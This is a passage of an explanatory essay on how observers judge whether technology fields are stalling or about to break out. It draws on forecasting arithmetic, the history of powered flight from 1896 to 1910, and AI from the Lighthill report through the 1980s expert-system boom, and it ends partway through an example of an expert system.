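# How well observers judge which technology fields are stagnating before they break out

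## What it means for a field to stall or break out

A technology field stagnates when its results on its own central problem improve little for a period, regardless of its funding or popularity. It breaks out when results improve far faster than before within a short period, or when someone first achieves a result that the field has long sought. Informed people have often declared a field stalled shortly before it broke out. They have also had high hopes for fields that then made little progress. How well observers can tell these cases apart beforehand is an old question. Engineers faced it with flying machines and biologists with the shapes of proteins, and it is now pressing for artificial intelligence (AI).

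Funders and researchers both act on judgments about whether a field has stalled. In 1965 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel that US research sponsors had set up under the engineer John Pierce, wrote of machine translation of general scientific text that "none is in immediate prospect". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the committee's report, published in November 1966, with ending substantial US funding of the field for about twenty years. He writes that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". Only a few American institutions had machine translation projects when Nelson (1967) covered the report for *Science*.

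AI forecasters also have to judge whether progress is slowing down or speeding up, because their timelines, which predict when AI will reach a stated level of ability, depend heavily on that judgment. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of an estimate that one company's AI was improving at about twice its historical rate. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they therefore call for a pause or a slower pace.

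### Three things "stalled" can mean

Someone who calls a field stalled may mean that its results have stopped improving, that money and people are leaving, or that nobody is adopting its products. These often happen together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others.

In an invented example, a few laboratories are trying to build a cheap battery from glass and salt, and their central problem is making it survive more charges. In the first year the best cell lasts 200 charges, and five years later it lasts 1,600. Over the same five years, two start-ups go bankrupt, half the researchers leave, and no one sells a battery, because buyers want at least 3,000 charges. An investor would call the field dead, even though its best cell lasts eight times as long as it did at the start. Then a carmaker invests a billion dollars. Researchers return and toy makers start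 buying the 1,600-charge cell because it is cheap, but the best cell doesn't improve for the next five years. The field stagnates in this second period, although the new money, researchers and customers make it look healthier than before.

The carmaker starts a boom, a rapid rise in money, people and expectations, whether or not results follow. A bust is the fall in money and expectations that comes after, and it may or may not be final. People who forecast a bust are therefore not forecasting stagnation. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. A crash meant that at least two of three things happened: OpenAI's annual revenue fell below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's fell below $400 million, or the chipmaker Nvidia took in less than $8.5 billion from data centres in a quarter.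 By April 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was in the $10 billion range, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Even if revenues had collapsed, AI systems could have kept improving.

Slow adoption can also mislead observers. *Timing Technology*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes the videophone, which appeared at the 1964 New York World's Fair but then failed to displace the telephone. Commentators concluded that people did not want to be seen while they talked. Decades later, people made video calls on their smartphones. The essay attributes the earlier failure to devices that weren't good enough.

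Even a judgment about results depends on what the observer considers the central problem. Pierce's committee counted only translation done without any human translating or editing, so rough output that a person then edited did not qualify, however useful it became.

The philosopher Johannes Branahl uses the word "stagnant" more narrowly. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, starts from Imre Lakatos, who divided research programmes into progressive ones, whose new predictions experiments at least partly confirm, and degenerating ones, which lack such success. Branahl adds a stagnant kind and sets four conditions for it:

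- Researchers in the programme themselves see the lack of empirical progress as a problem.
- No rival programme is overtaking it.
- The obstacle is an outside limit, such as an experiment that nobody can afford or build, and neither bad theory nor the plain completion of the work.
- The problem matters too much to abandon.

Branahl argues that nobody can judge such a programme promising or hopeless until the limit lifts. Branahl's examples come from fundamental physics, and the conditions are too strict for technology, where a poor method can hold a field back just as a missing component can, but the condition about outside limits is useful. Virtual reality spent decades waiting for cheap screens, sensors and batteries. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, blamed component costs, and *Timing Technology* argues that no virtual reality project could have lowered them, because that took the manufacture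 of billions of smartphones. Such a field can break out because of events elsewhere, and its own statistics may give little warning.

### Four outcomes, and the one that people quote

A field that observers call stalled may stay stalled or break out, and one they call booming may deliver or fizzle. The famous quotations about experts who misjudged technology nearly all concern fields that someone called stalled and that then broke out. Hardly anyone remembers the sceptics who were right about machines that never worked. Scholars of forecasting still dispute the effects of this selection.

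Weather forecasters faced a version of this problem in 1884. That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps predicted whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of eighteen districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the pooled results. Finley's counts fill the four cells if "no tornado" stands for "stalled" and a tornado for a breakout.

| | No breakout followed | A breakout followed |
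|---|---|---|
| Observers called the field stalled | It stayed stalled (Finley: 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado) | It broke out (Finley: 23 missed tornadoes) |
| Observers called the field booming | It fizzled (Finley: 72 false alarms) | It delivered (Finley: 28 tornadoes correctly forecast) |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Later that year the logician C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure, which is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51, or 55%) minus the share of quiet occasions on which Finley raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752, or just under 3%). Finley scores 0.52 on this measure, and a forecaster who always says no scores zero.

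If only the 23 missed tornadoes had survived in the archives, a reader would conclude that Finley's "no tornado" forecasts were worthless, though they were right 2,680 times out of 2,703. A collection of sceptics' quotations has the same gap. It includes mistaken verdicts of stagnation but not the total number of such verdicts, so the error rate can't be calculated from it. Neither can Peirce's measure, which needs all four counts.

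This does not mean that technology sceptics are right 99% of the time. Finley's figure was so high because tornadoes struck on fewer than 2% of the occasions. The matching number for technology would be a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of similar cases. Quotations cannot provide a base rate for stalled fields.

### What observers can measure

Observers can use four kinds of measurable evidence to judge whether a field is stagnating. Funding is an input measure, like the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Publications and patents count the work researchers record, and citations count how often later authors refer to it. Performance measures are repeated tests of how well the technology does its job, such as its error rate, its cost or the distance it flies. Only performance measures bear directly on stagnation. The others need a further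 argument to connect them with results. One attempt to make that connection, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), uses patent data to estimate how fast technologies improve.

Measuring performance can also correct an observer's impression of progress. The research group METR tracks the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI systems complete half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of that length at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. The year fell short of what had seemed possible, because Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress and found no very large jumps. But by this measure AI was improving about 50% faster than it had historically. Test scores can also mislead, since they flatten when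 systems approach full marks, even if the technology is still improving, and a field can improve on a test that misses its central problem.

Timing matters as much as the kind of measure. A leading indicator changes before a breakout or bust, while a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Citations usually lag a breakthrough, since other researchers must do and publish their own work before they can cite it. Funding can lead a breakout by paying for the equipment that makes it possible, or it can arrive because the breakout has already happened. In machine translation, US funding fell after ALPAC's verdict, so the later lack of projects was not independent evidence that the field was hopeless.

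### Why a verdict needs a date and a probability

Suppose a stalled field has a 4% chance of breaking out in any given year. A sceptic who says every January "not this year" will be right 96% of the time, close to Finley's rate. The chance that seventeen years pass without a breakout, though, is 0.96 multiplied by itself seventeen times:

0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50

The chance of a breakout within seventeen years is therefore about 50%. The sceptic and an enthusiast who says "quite possibly within seventeen years" may hold the same view, even though they sound like opponents.

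Short deadlines also make good forecasts hard to tell from bad ones. One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In this field, a forecaster who gives the coming year a 0% chance averages 0.040, and one who gives the correct 4% averages 0.038. With a seventeen-year deadline, a forecast of 0% averages 0.50 and the correct forecast of 50% averages 0.25, a much larger difference.

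Nobody knows the yearly chance in a real field, and it need not stay constant. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) addresses the unknown chance for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors*, the model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). After twenty-three fruitless years, that gives 1/25, the same 4% as before. But the chance of a breakout in the next seventeen years is 17/41, or about 41%, which is lower than if the yearly chance stayed at 4%, because every further failure lowers the estimate.

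Laplace's rule would also give a new field a 50% chance of success in its first year, which is far too high for a hard problem, so Davidson lets the forecaster choose that first-trial probability. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the model's central estimates for AGI range from the middle of the century to as early as the 2030s, depending heavily on the forecaster's choices. The earlier dates result from allowing for rapid growth in computing power.

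The same arithmetic can convert a long-range forecast into yearly chances. Members of a panel at the funder Open Philanthropy put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts these figures into yearly chances of roughly 0.5% and 3% over twenty years. Even the panellist at 45% could therefore have been about 97% confident that AGI would not arrive in a given year.

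Without a date, a verdict can move from one cell of the table to another. ALPAC was right about machine translation if "immediate prospect" meant five years. According to Hutchins, the public concluded that the field was hopeless, which proved wrong, since software now translates scientific text unaided. Enthusiasts' verdicts also depend on the date. Optimism about selling pet food online looked wrong when shares in Pets.com fell to almost nothing. It looked better in 2019, when, as *Timing Technology* notes, the online pet food seller Chewy filed for a multi-billion-dollar stock offering. Lakatos set no time limit for progress, and Branahl quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's complaint about this: "why not wait a bit longer?" Sceptics and enthusiasts can both use that question to defend their verdicts indefinitely.

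Some people have recently ruled out that escape by betting. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet at three-to-one odds that AI would not, by 2030, write papers on its own as good as the best published in 2025. Those odds break even if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding. By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, according to a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Litt conceded in August. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, no AI paper had yet met the terms, but Litt thought one would very soon.

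The terms of a bet can reveal little about what the bettors believe. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set ten tasks, a panel of judges and a deadline. Marcus, a critic of generative AI, will owe $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the tasks by then, and Brundage, a policy researcher more optimistic about AI, will owe $20,000 if it cannot. These terms favor Marcus on average if AI's chance of success is below about 91%, so readers can infer almost nothing from them about what he thinks the chance is, and both men warn against trying.

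Forecasts that state dates and quantities can be scored more precisely. The scenario *AI 2027* included numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

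## Powered flight, 1896 to 1910

The aeroplane is the best-known technology that eminent people dismissed just before it worked, and writers on AI still cite it as a warning to sceptics. On 22 October 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested in a magazine article that human flight might be an insoluble problem. Eight weeks later, on 17 December, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights. Newcomb had thought carefully about the problem, though, and some of his reasoning was sound.

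### From boom to bust to flight

In an article for The Century in September 1908, the Wrights called the years from 1885 to 1900 a period of "unexampled activity in aëronautics". One high point came on 6 May 1896, when Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, launched an unpiloted steam-driven model from a houseboat on the Potomac River. The model weighed about 25 pounds and flew 3,300 feet, according to Monash University's *Samuel Pierpont Langley*, and a similar one flew 4,790 feet that November. In 1898 the US War Department gave Langley $50,000 to build a version that could carry a man.

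Other experimenters worked on gliders. Otto Lilienthal, in Germany, balanced his by shifting his body. He died in a crash in the summer of 1896. The engineer Octave Chanute, who tested gliders in the United States in 1896 and 1897, argued in *Chanute Experiments* that a person should ride in a full-sized machine, because models seldom fly the same way twice in the open air and have no pilot to report what happened.

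By 1900 the boom was over. The inventor Hiram Maxim had given up after spending $100,000, and a machine that Clément Ader built at the French government's expense had failed. The glider pilot Percy Pilcher had died in a glider crash, as Lilienthal had, and Chanute had slowed down. The Wrights recalled that the public by then classed believers in flight with "the inventors of perpetual motion".

The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, began experiments at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in October 1900. They thought that earlier experimenters had failed mainly at balance, so they built wings that the pilot could twist in flight to keep the machine level. In 1901 they reported glides of over 300 feet, but that year's glider lifted far less than they had calculated. They suspected that the standard tables of air pressure were wrong, so they built testing machines and measured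 nearly fifty wing surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly a thousand glides, several longer than 600 feet.

Flight was therefore in a bust after 1900, with less money and public interest, but it was not stagnating, because results on the central problem were improving quickly.

Langley's piloted machine, the Aerodrome, got most of the attention. On 7 October 1903 it fell into the river during launch with the engineer Charles Manly aboard. Langley blamed the launching gear, as Scientific American reported in *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*. On 8 December it collapsed in mid-air during another launch. These accidents revealed little about whether a sound machine could fly. Glenn Curtiss flew the Aerodrome in 1914, but only after more than thirty major modifications, so that flight is poor evidence for the original design. Nine days after Langley's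 second failure, the Wrights' machine flew for 12 seconds on its first flight and covered 852 feet in 59 seconds on its fourth.

### Newcomb's argument from size

Newcomb had set out the main argument two years earlier in *Is the Airship Coming?*, which McClure's Magazine published in September 1901. He imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger one weighs eight times as much, because volume grows as the cube of length, but its wings have only four times the area. Its engine gives between four and eight times the power. Newcomb concluded that smaller machines fly better, and that the first successful one would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry "nothing heavier than an insect". He thought inventors would need "some new metal or some new force" to carry a man.

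The Wrights had met the same law as boys, when they built ever larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse. But a machine with more weight on each square foot of wing can still fly if it goes faster. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift equals weight. If the weight grows eightfold and the wing area fourfold, v² has to double, so the larger machine must fly √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. The power it needs is its drag multiplied by its speed. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, drag grows eightfold along with the weight, and the required power grows by a factor of

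8 × √2 ≈ 11.3

(The Wrights wrote that doubling the size takes eight times the power, which leaves out the extra speed.)

The engine in the larger copy weighs eight times as much, so each pound of it must deliver 41% more power. Newcomb was right that, for any given design and quality of engine, a machine above a certain size can't fly, but that limit rises steeply as engines improve. An engine with twice the power per pound could lift a machine four times as long and 64 times as heavy, provided the structure held together.

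The machines themselves show where that limit stood. The notes to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* include a letter by Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain and glider builder, that gives the weight and power of the Wrights' finished machine.

| Machine | Weight (pounds) | Engine (horsepower) | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langley's steam model, 1896 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Langley's Aerodrome with pilot, 1903 | 750 | 52 | 14 |
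| The Wrights' machine as first designed | 600 | 8 | 75 |
| The Wrights' machine as flown, 1903 | 747 | 12 | 62 |

The Aerodrome weighed thirty times as much as the 1896 steam model. An exact copy of the model at that weight would be about 3.1 times as long and, by the rule above, would need about 53 horsepower. Manly's engine produced 52. The close match is partly luck, since the Aerodrome was not an exact copy and never flew freely in 1903. But in seven years Langley's team had raised the power available per pound of aircraft by about 70%, or roughly 8% a year, using steel and petrol, without any new force. Newcomb's 1901 article treated engine performance as nearly fixed. It also overlooked the steam model, which had already flown more than half a mile, and whose flights Alexander Graham Bell had described in *Nature* in 1896.

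The Wrights needed less than a quarter of the Aerodrome's power per pound, and less than the 1896 model had. They had better data on wings, and their propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, which they estimated was about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. One of Langley's steam plants of the 1890s weighed 7 pounds per horsepower. If a larger plant had kept that ratio, one of twelve horsepower would have weighed 84 pounds, a ninth of the weight of the Wrights' machine. An observer who watched only engines might therefore have expected flight several years too early, because experimenters still could not control an aircraft.

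Builders could also escape the cube law by changing the design. Langley tested a quarter-size Aerodrome that weighed 42 pounds. An exact copy at four times the scale would have weighed 64 times as much, or nearly 2,700 pounds, but the full-size machine with its pilot weighed 750 pounds, only about 18 times as much. Newcomb had warned that thinner parts would be weaker, and the full-size Aerodrome may have lost strength this way. According to Monash University's account, Langley neglected the greater stresses on a large machine.

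Newcomb later conceded part of this in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He accepted Bell's point that a builder could avoid the law by in effect combining many small machines, and said that it applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". Builders did not have to keep to one model, so the law could not show that flight was impossible. Newcomb also acknowledged there that a tilted plane can bear any weight if it moves fast enough, but he objected that the pilot could not safely slow down, asking "How is he ever going to stop?"

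Glider pilots had already answered that question, because they landed without an engine after every glide. Ptak (2020) summarises a German review from March 1903, seven months before Newcomb's article, in which a writer named Nimführ reported some 700 glides by the Wrights, the longest 189 metres. Nimführ praised the brothers' exact control and noted that flights of several kilometres would require an engine.

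Newcomb also argued from history. People had tried to fly for centuries, and he thought that problems which had defeated everyone for so long were almost never solved without the discovery of something entirely new. Like Laplace's rule, this is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a field. But it assumes that all attempts are alike, and the attempts of 1902 used measurements that nobody had in 1900. Newcomb's comparison with squaring the circle was weaker, because mathematicians had proved that problem insoluble and nobody had proved anything similar about flight.

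### What the sceptics said

Some of the best-known remarks from these years have no traceable source, and others have changed in the retelling. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* lists a 1902 remark attributed to Newcomb, that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", and notes that people always quote it without a source. Books also attribute to Newcomb, again without a source, a remark that astronomers were nearing the limit of what they could know. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin's supposed verdict of 1895, "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", without naming a publication.

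Newcomb made his strongest authentic statement in the 1906 book. He wrote that no possible combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine in which men would fly long distances, and that the demonstration of this was "as complete as it is possible" for the demonstration of a physical fact to be. By then the Wrights had flown 24 miles in a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine. Newcomb explained in the preface that the chapter came mainly from the October 1903 article in the *Independent* and partly from *McClure's*.

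The extracts from the 1903 article in Today in Science History are milder than the book. In 1903 Newcomb thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would bring natural forces that let people fly between continents; in the book he called this "not impossible". The article also compared flight with squaring the circle but added, "I do not claim that this is a necessary conclusion", a caveat the book leaves out when it repeats the comparison. Newcomb's published verdict therefore became harsher after the Wrights had flown. He may have disbelieved the reports of their flights, as most people did.

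The *New York Times* editorials are genuine. In *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, on 9 October 1903, the newspaper wrote that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine "in from one million to ten million years". This was a joke about evolution, which the writer supposed had taken a thousand years or more to fit a bird for flight, though popular lists present it as a forecast. The editorial also argued seriously that no workshop could build a machine precisely enough to match its designer's calculations. On 10 December, two days after Langley's second failure, the newspaper advised him to stop. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes its view that for such investigators "there are more useful employments".

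Other people took the October failure calmly. Scientific American regarded it as "one step in the solution" of the problem. In August, Langley had warned in *The Langley Airship* that publicity might create "quite unfounded expectations", and noted that his earlier successes had come only after initial failures. Remarks like these rarely appear in collections of bad predictions.

Wilbur Wright's pessimism is harder to check. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he said in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908 that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He was recalling a private conversation seven years later, for comic effect. The Wrights' article in The Century is consistent with his account, describing their 1901 results as "far from encouraging" and everyone in the field as "groping in the dark". If Wilbur did say it, one of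 the best-informed people alive was wrong by 48 years. The discouraging results were still useful, because the shortfall in lift led the brothers to doubt the old tables and make new ones.

### Acceptance, 1904 to 1908

Only five people besides the Wrights saw the flights of December 1903. When Ferber heard about the flights the next month, he called them "not as wonderful as they say", though he granted that they were something new. In 1904 the brothers moved to a cow pasture near Dayton and invited the press, but the engine ran badly and the reporters lost interest. Later news of longer flights didn't impress the reporters, since airships had flown farther and few journalists distinguished airships from aeroplanes. They compared distances and overlooked the central problem, which was to fly without a gas bag.

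On 5 October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. More than two months later, Scientific American reported that the year's only successful flying had been done in balloons. In *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, Fred Kelly, the Wrights' authorized biographer, attributes much of this disbelief to Newcomb and other scientists, whose articles editors had read. That is plausible, but Kelly offers little direct evidence. Dan Kumler, a Dayton newspaper editor at the time, told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it", and added that he and his colleagues had been "just plain dumb".

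Some of the doubt was reasonable. In 1905 the US Army's Board of Ordnance told the Wrights that it would not act until someone had demonstrated a machine that could fly level and carry an operator. The Wrights had such a machine but did not fly it between October 1905 and May 1908, while they built new machines and negotiated with possible buyers. In November 1907 Ernest Archdeacon, a leading member of the Aéro-Club, said he doubted "more and more" that they had been the first to fly, according to a note in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*.

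By then Europeans were flying too. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris in 1906, and in January 1908 Henri Farman flew a circular course of more than a kilometre. The US Army agreed in 1908 to pay $25,000 for a Wright machine if it passed a set of tests. Wilbur's first public flight in France, near Le Mans on 8 August 1908, convinced most of the remaining doubters. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* quotes him as writing afterwards that the world was "ready to believe that we can do everything".

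People inside the field also misjudged one another's progress. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur recalled that Archdeacon, Santos-Dumont and Ferber had once expected the French to surpass the Wrights within three months. Two years later they had not. Wilbur himself forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. This forecast is hard to score because Chanute had told the French about the Wrights' gliders in 1903, and Wilbur did not say how much outside help a solution could involve and still count as independent.

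### Patents and publications

Patents and publications are a second record of the field, and neither clearly signalled the breakout in advance. *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025) covers about 14,000 aeronautical patents from some twenty countries, most of them from France, the United States, Britain and Germany. Up to 1905, annual filings grew by 5 to 7% a year, about as fast as patents in general. An observer in 1903 who extended that trend would have expected filings to double in ten to fourteen years. Instead they more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910, growing by at least 59% a year on average.

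The number of publications grew in a similar way. Meyer counted them mainly from a bibliography that the Smithsonian's librarian, Paul Brockett, issued in 1910, and estimated the figures after 1909 from a later volume. An observer in 1903 could have inferred from the steady growth in both series that people had not abandoned the field, whatever the public thought, but not that success was close.

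Newcomers arrived later still. Meyer dates each person's entry by their first patent or publication and finds a slow rise until 1907, then a rush that lasted until 1910. The increase in patents in 1906 therefore came mostly from people already in the field. Most of the 1908 to 1910 entrants seem to have filed one patent, perhaps in several countries, and then disappeared. Company involvement and the share of engineers among newcomers would not have alerted anyone in 1903 either.

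| Meyer's figures | 1880–99 | 1900–05 | 1906–10 | 1911–14 | 1915–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who were engineers (where occupation is known) | 31.5% | 31.5% | 45.7% | 40.5% | 41.9% |
| Patents with a firm as applicant | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 24.3% |
| Patents that repeat or add to an earlier one | 45.1% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 42.0% | 31.8% |

The patent counts overstate new invention, because around 40% of filings repeated or added to an earlier one. They also mostly leave out engines, although lighter engines mattered a great deal, and they omit inventors such as Santos-Dumont, who refused on principle to patent aircraft. After 1910 the counts understated new invention. Patenting declined, and it kept declining during the First World War, partly because inventors did not want the enemy to read their designs, even as spending on aircraft research rose sharply.

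Inventors' choice of designs changed before patent totals did. Balloons and other lighter-than-air craft accounted for more than half of the patents before 1900 and fewer than 20% after 1910. The share with fixed wings rose from under 20% in the 1880s to over half after 1908. The change was sharpest from 1903 to 1905, before most people had heard of the Wrights' flight and before anyone manufactured aeroplanes. Meyer infers that many inventors were well informed and responded quickly to news. One source of news was Chanute's 1903 talk in Paris about the Wrights' gliders, which, according to Dayton History Books, revived French interest in flying machines when belief in them was at its lowest.

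The design share therefore changed several years before public acceptance, but only slightly before the flight itself, if at all. By December 1903 an observer could have seen no more than the first year of the sharpest change, and patent offices usually took months to grant a patent. The figures would also have been hard to compile. Meyer's team classified the designs a century later, often by reading the texts and diagrams. At the time, the German patent office filed many flying machines under "Sport", the Hungarian office filed them under railways, and only Britain had a simple category for aeronautics.

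## Artificial intelligence, from the Lighthill report of 1973 to the image contest of 2012

For most of its history, artificial intelligence had no test as simple as the one aviation had by 1908, when anyone could go and see whether a machine flew. People still argue about which of the field's slumps were real. From the 1960s its best-known researchers favoured the symbolic approach, in which programmers write knowledge down as symbols and rules and a computer reasons with them. Others worked on neural networks, webs of simple units whose connections a computer adjusts by training on examples. The symbolic researchers promised a great deal. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in "much less than 25 years", according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications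 of the ACM.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Researchers at Edinburgh, the main British centre, also wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an opinion from an outsider, James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it with four replies as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He warned that it was a lay person's view after two months of study. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

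Historians doubt that the survey was fully independent. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that the council worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised, and Agar shows that the council steered Lighthill at the start. Haigh says that the purpose was to justify ending support for Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. A later commentary, *Lighthill 17 years on end of a shotgun divorce*, denies that the council itself commissioned the survey, because the council had already published a review by its own computing committee. In that review, a panel of computer professionals recommended special encouragement for AI. The council therefore had a favourable expert opinion as well as Lighthill's unfavourable one, but only Lighthill's became famous.

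Lighthill divided AI research into three kinds. He respected advanced automation, such as machines that read print, and computer models of the nervous system, though he thought both had achieved less than people had hoped. He was much harsher about what he called "Building Robots", which included work on vision, language and common-sense problem solving. Researchers defended this work as a bridge between automation and biology, but Lighthill thought it was failing. Programs succeeded only when their authors supplied a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

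Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the way that possibilities multiply with every step a program looks ahead. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a program that looks four turns ahead must examine 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. A fifth turn raises the number to 24.3 million. A computer thirty times as fast can look only one turn further ahead in the same time. If computers double in speed every two years, a thirtyfold increase takes about ten years.

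Lighthill's argument, like Newcomb's argument from size, is correct for one design but misleading about the whole field. Programmers can avoid much of the search. Alpha-beta pruning, which was already in use, skips moves that cannot change the program's choice. At best it halves the exponent, so the same computer can look twice as far ahead. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that nobody could yet tell how much such shortcuts would help.

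Lighthill's critics disputed how he divided up the field more than his account of its results. Sutherland argued that the work Lighthill called a bridge was basic research into how intelligence can work, and that most of the field's new ideas came from it. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their views, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed". But in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy also called the field "only moderately successful" and complained that many papers announced what a program had done without explaining how it worked.

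Two of the four published replies largely supported Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, called AI a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought. Most of these people had a stake in the debate. Michie was asking for a computer, and Bushell describes growing friction in the department that Michie and Longuet-Higgins had shared.

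Sutherland's one claim about results was that progress on the central problems "seems to be accelerating rather than decelerating". Much of his evidence was a series of new programming languages, including PLANNER, which were tools for getting results rather than results. McCarthy listed PLANNER among the general schemes whose supporters had published predictions that proved wrong.

Lighthill tried to look 25 years ahead, to about 1997, so his opinions can be compared with what happened.

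| Lighthill in 1972 | The late 1990s |
|---|---|
| Recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach" | Commercial machines read handwritten digits on cheques |
| Spending on recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" | Personal computers transcribed continuous speech usably |
| Chess masters easily beat the best programs | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
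| AI would split into separate specialities | It largely had |
| Students of the field did not expect a general system that could learn from a large body of knowledge before 2000 | Nobody had built one |

Lighthill was right about the state of the field in 1972 and about general-purpose programs, but wrong about handwriting, which machines learned to read from examples. The optimists' predictions were less accurate. Scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that depended on chess programs improving by 1978. In a 1986 interview that Agar cites, Lighthill said, "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

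### A winter with more members

Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. The academic establishment lacked confidence in the field for almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new government support. Many accounts describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter" in both Britain and the United States, a period when the field had little money and a poor reputation.

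Haigh argues that there was no such winter. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by about 23% a year in the supposed depths of the winter, up from about 19% a year before it. The whole association grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books through the 1970s.

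American funding did tighten, but Lighthill's part in that is unclear. Haigh points instead to a 1973 law that barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from paying for work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had given most of its AI money to a few well-connected laboratories, whose members were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. Their experience may have shaped how the field remembers the decade.

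The membership figures are good evidence against a general bust, but they measure input and do not show that results were improving. Lighthill's judgment was about results, so he and Haigh can both be right. Haigh writes that the symbolic methods "conspicuously failed to deliver on Simon's central promises". An observer in 1978 who expected membership to keep growing would have been right about the next few years, but the boom that followed relied on a method with narrow uses.

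### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Lighthill had noticed that programs worked when they contained detailed knowledge of one subject, and he had praised DENDRAL, which worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements. The boom of the 1980s began from the same observation. Companies interviewed specialists in other fields, wrote down their knowledge as rules and sold the result as an "expert system".

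Such a system has a list of known facts, a list of if-then rules and a program that applies the rules to the facts. In an invented example, a garage has a system with two rules:

1. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
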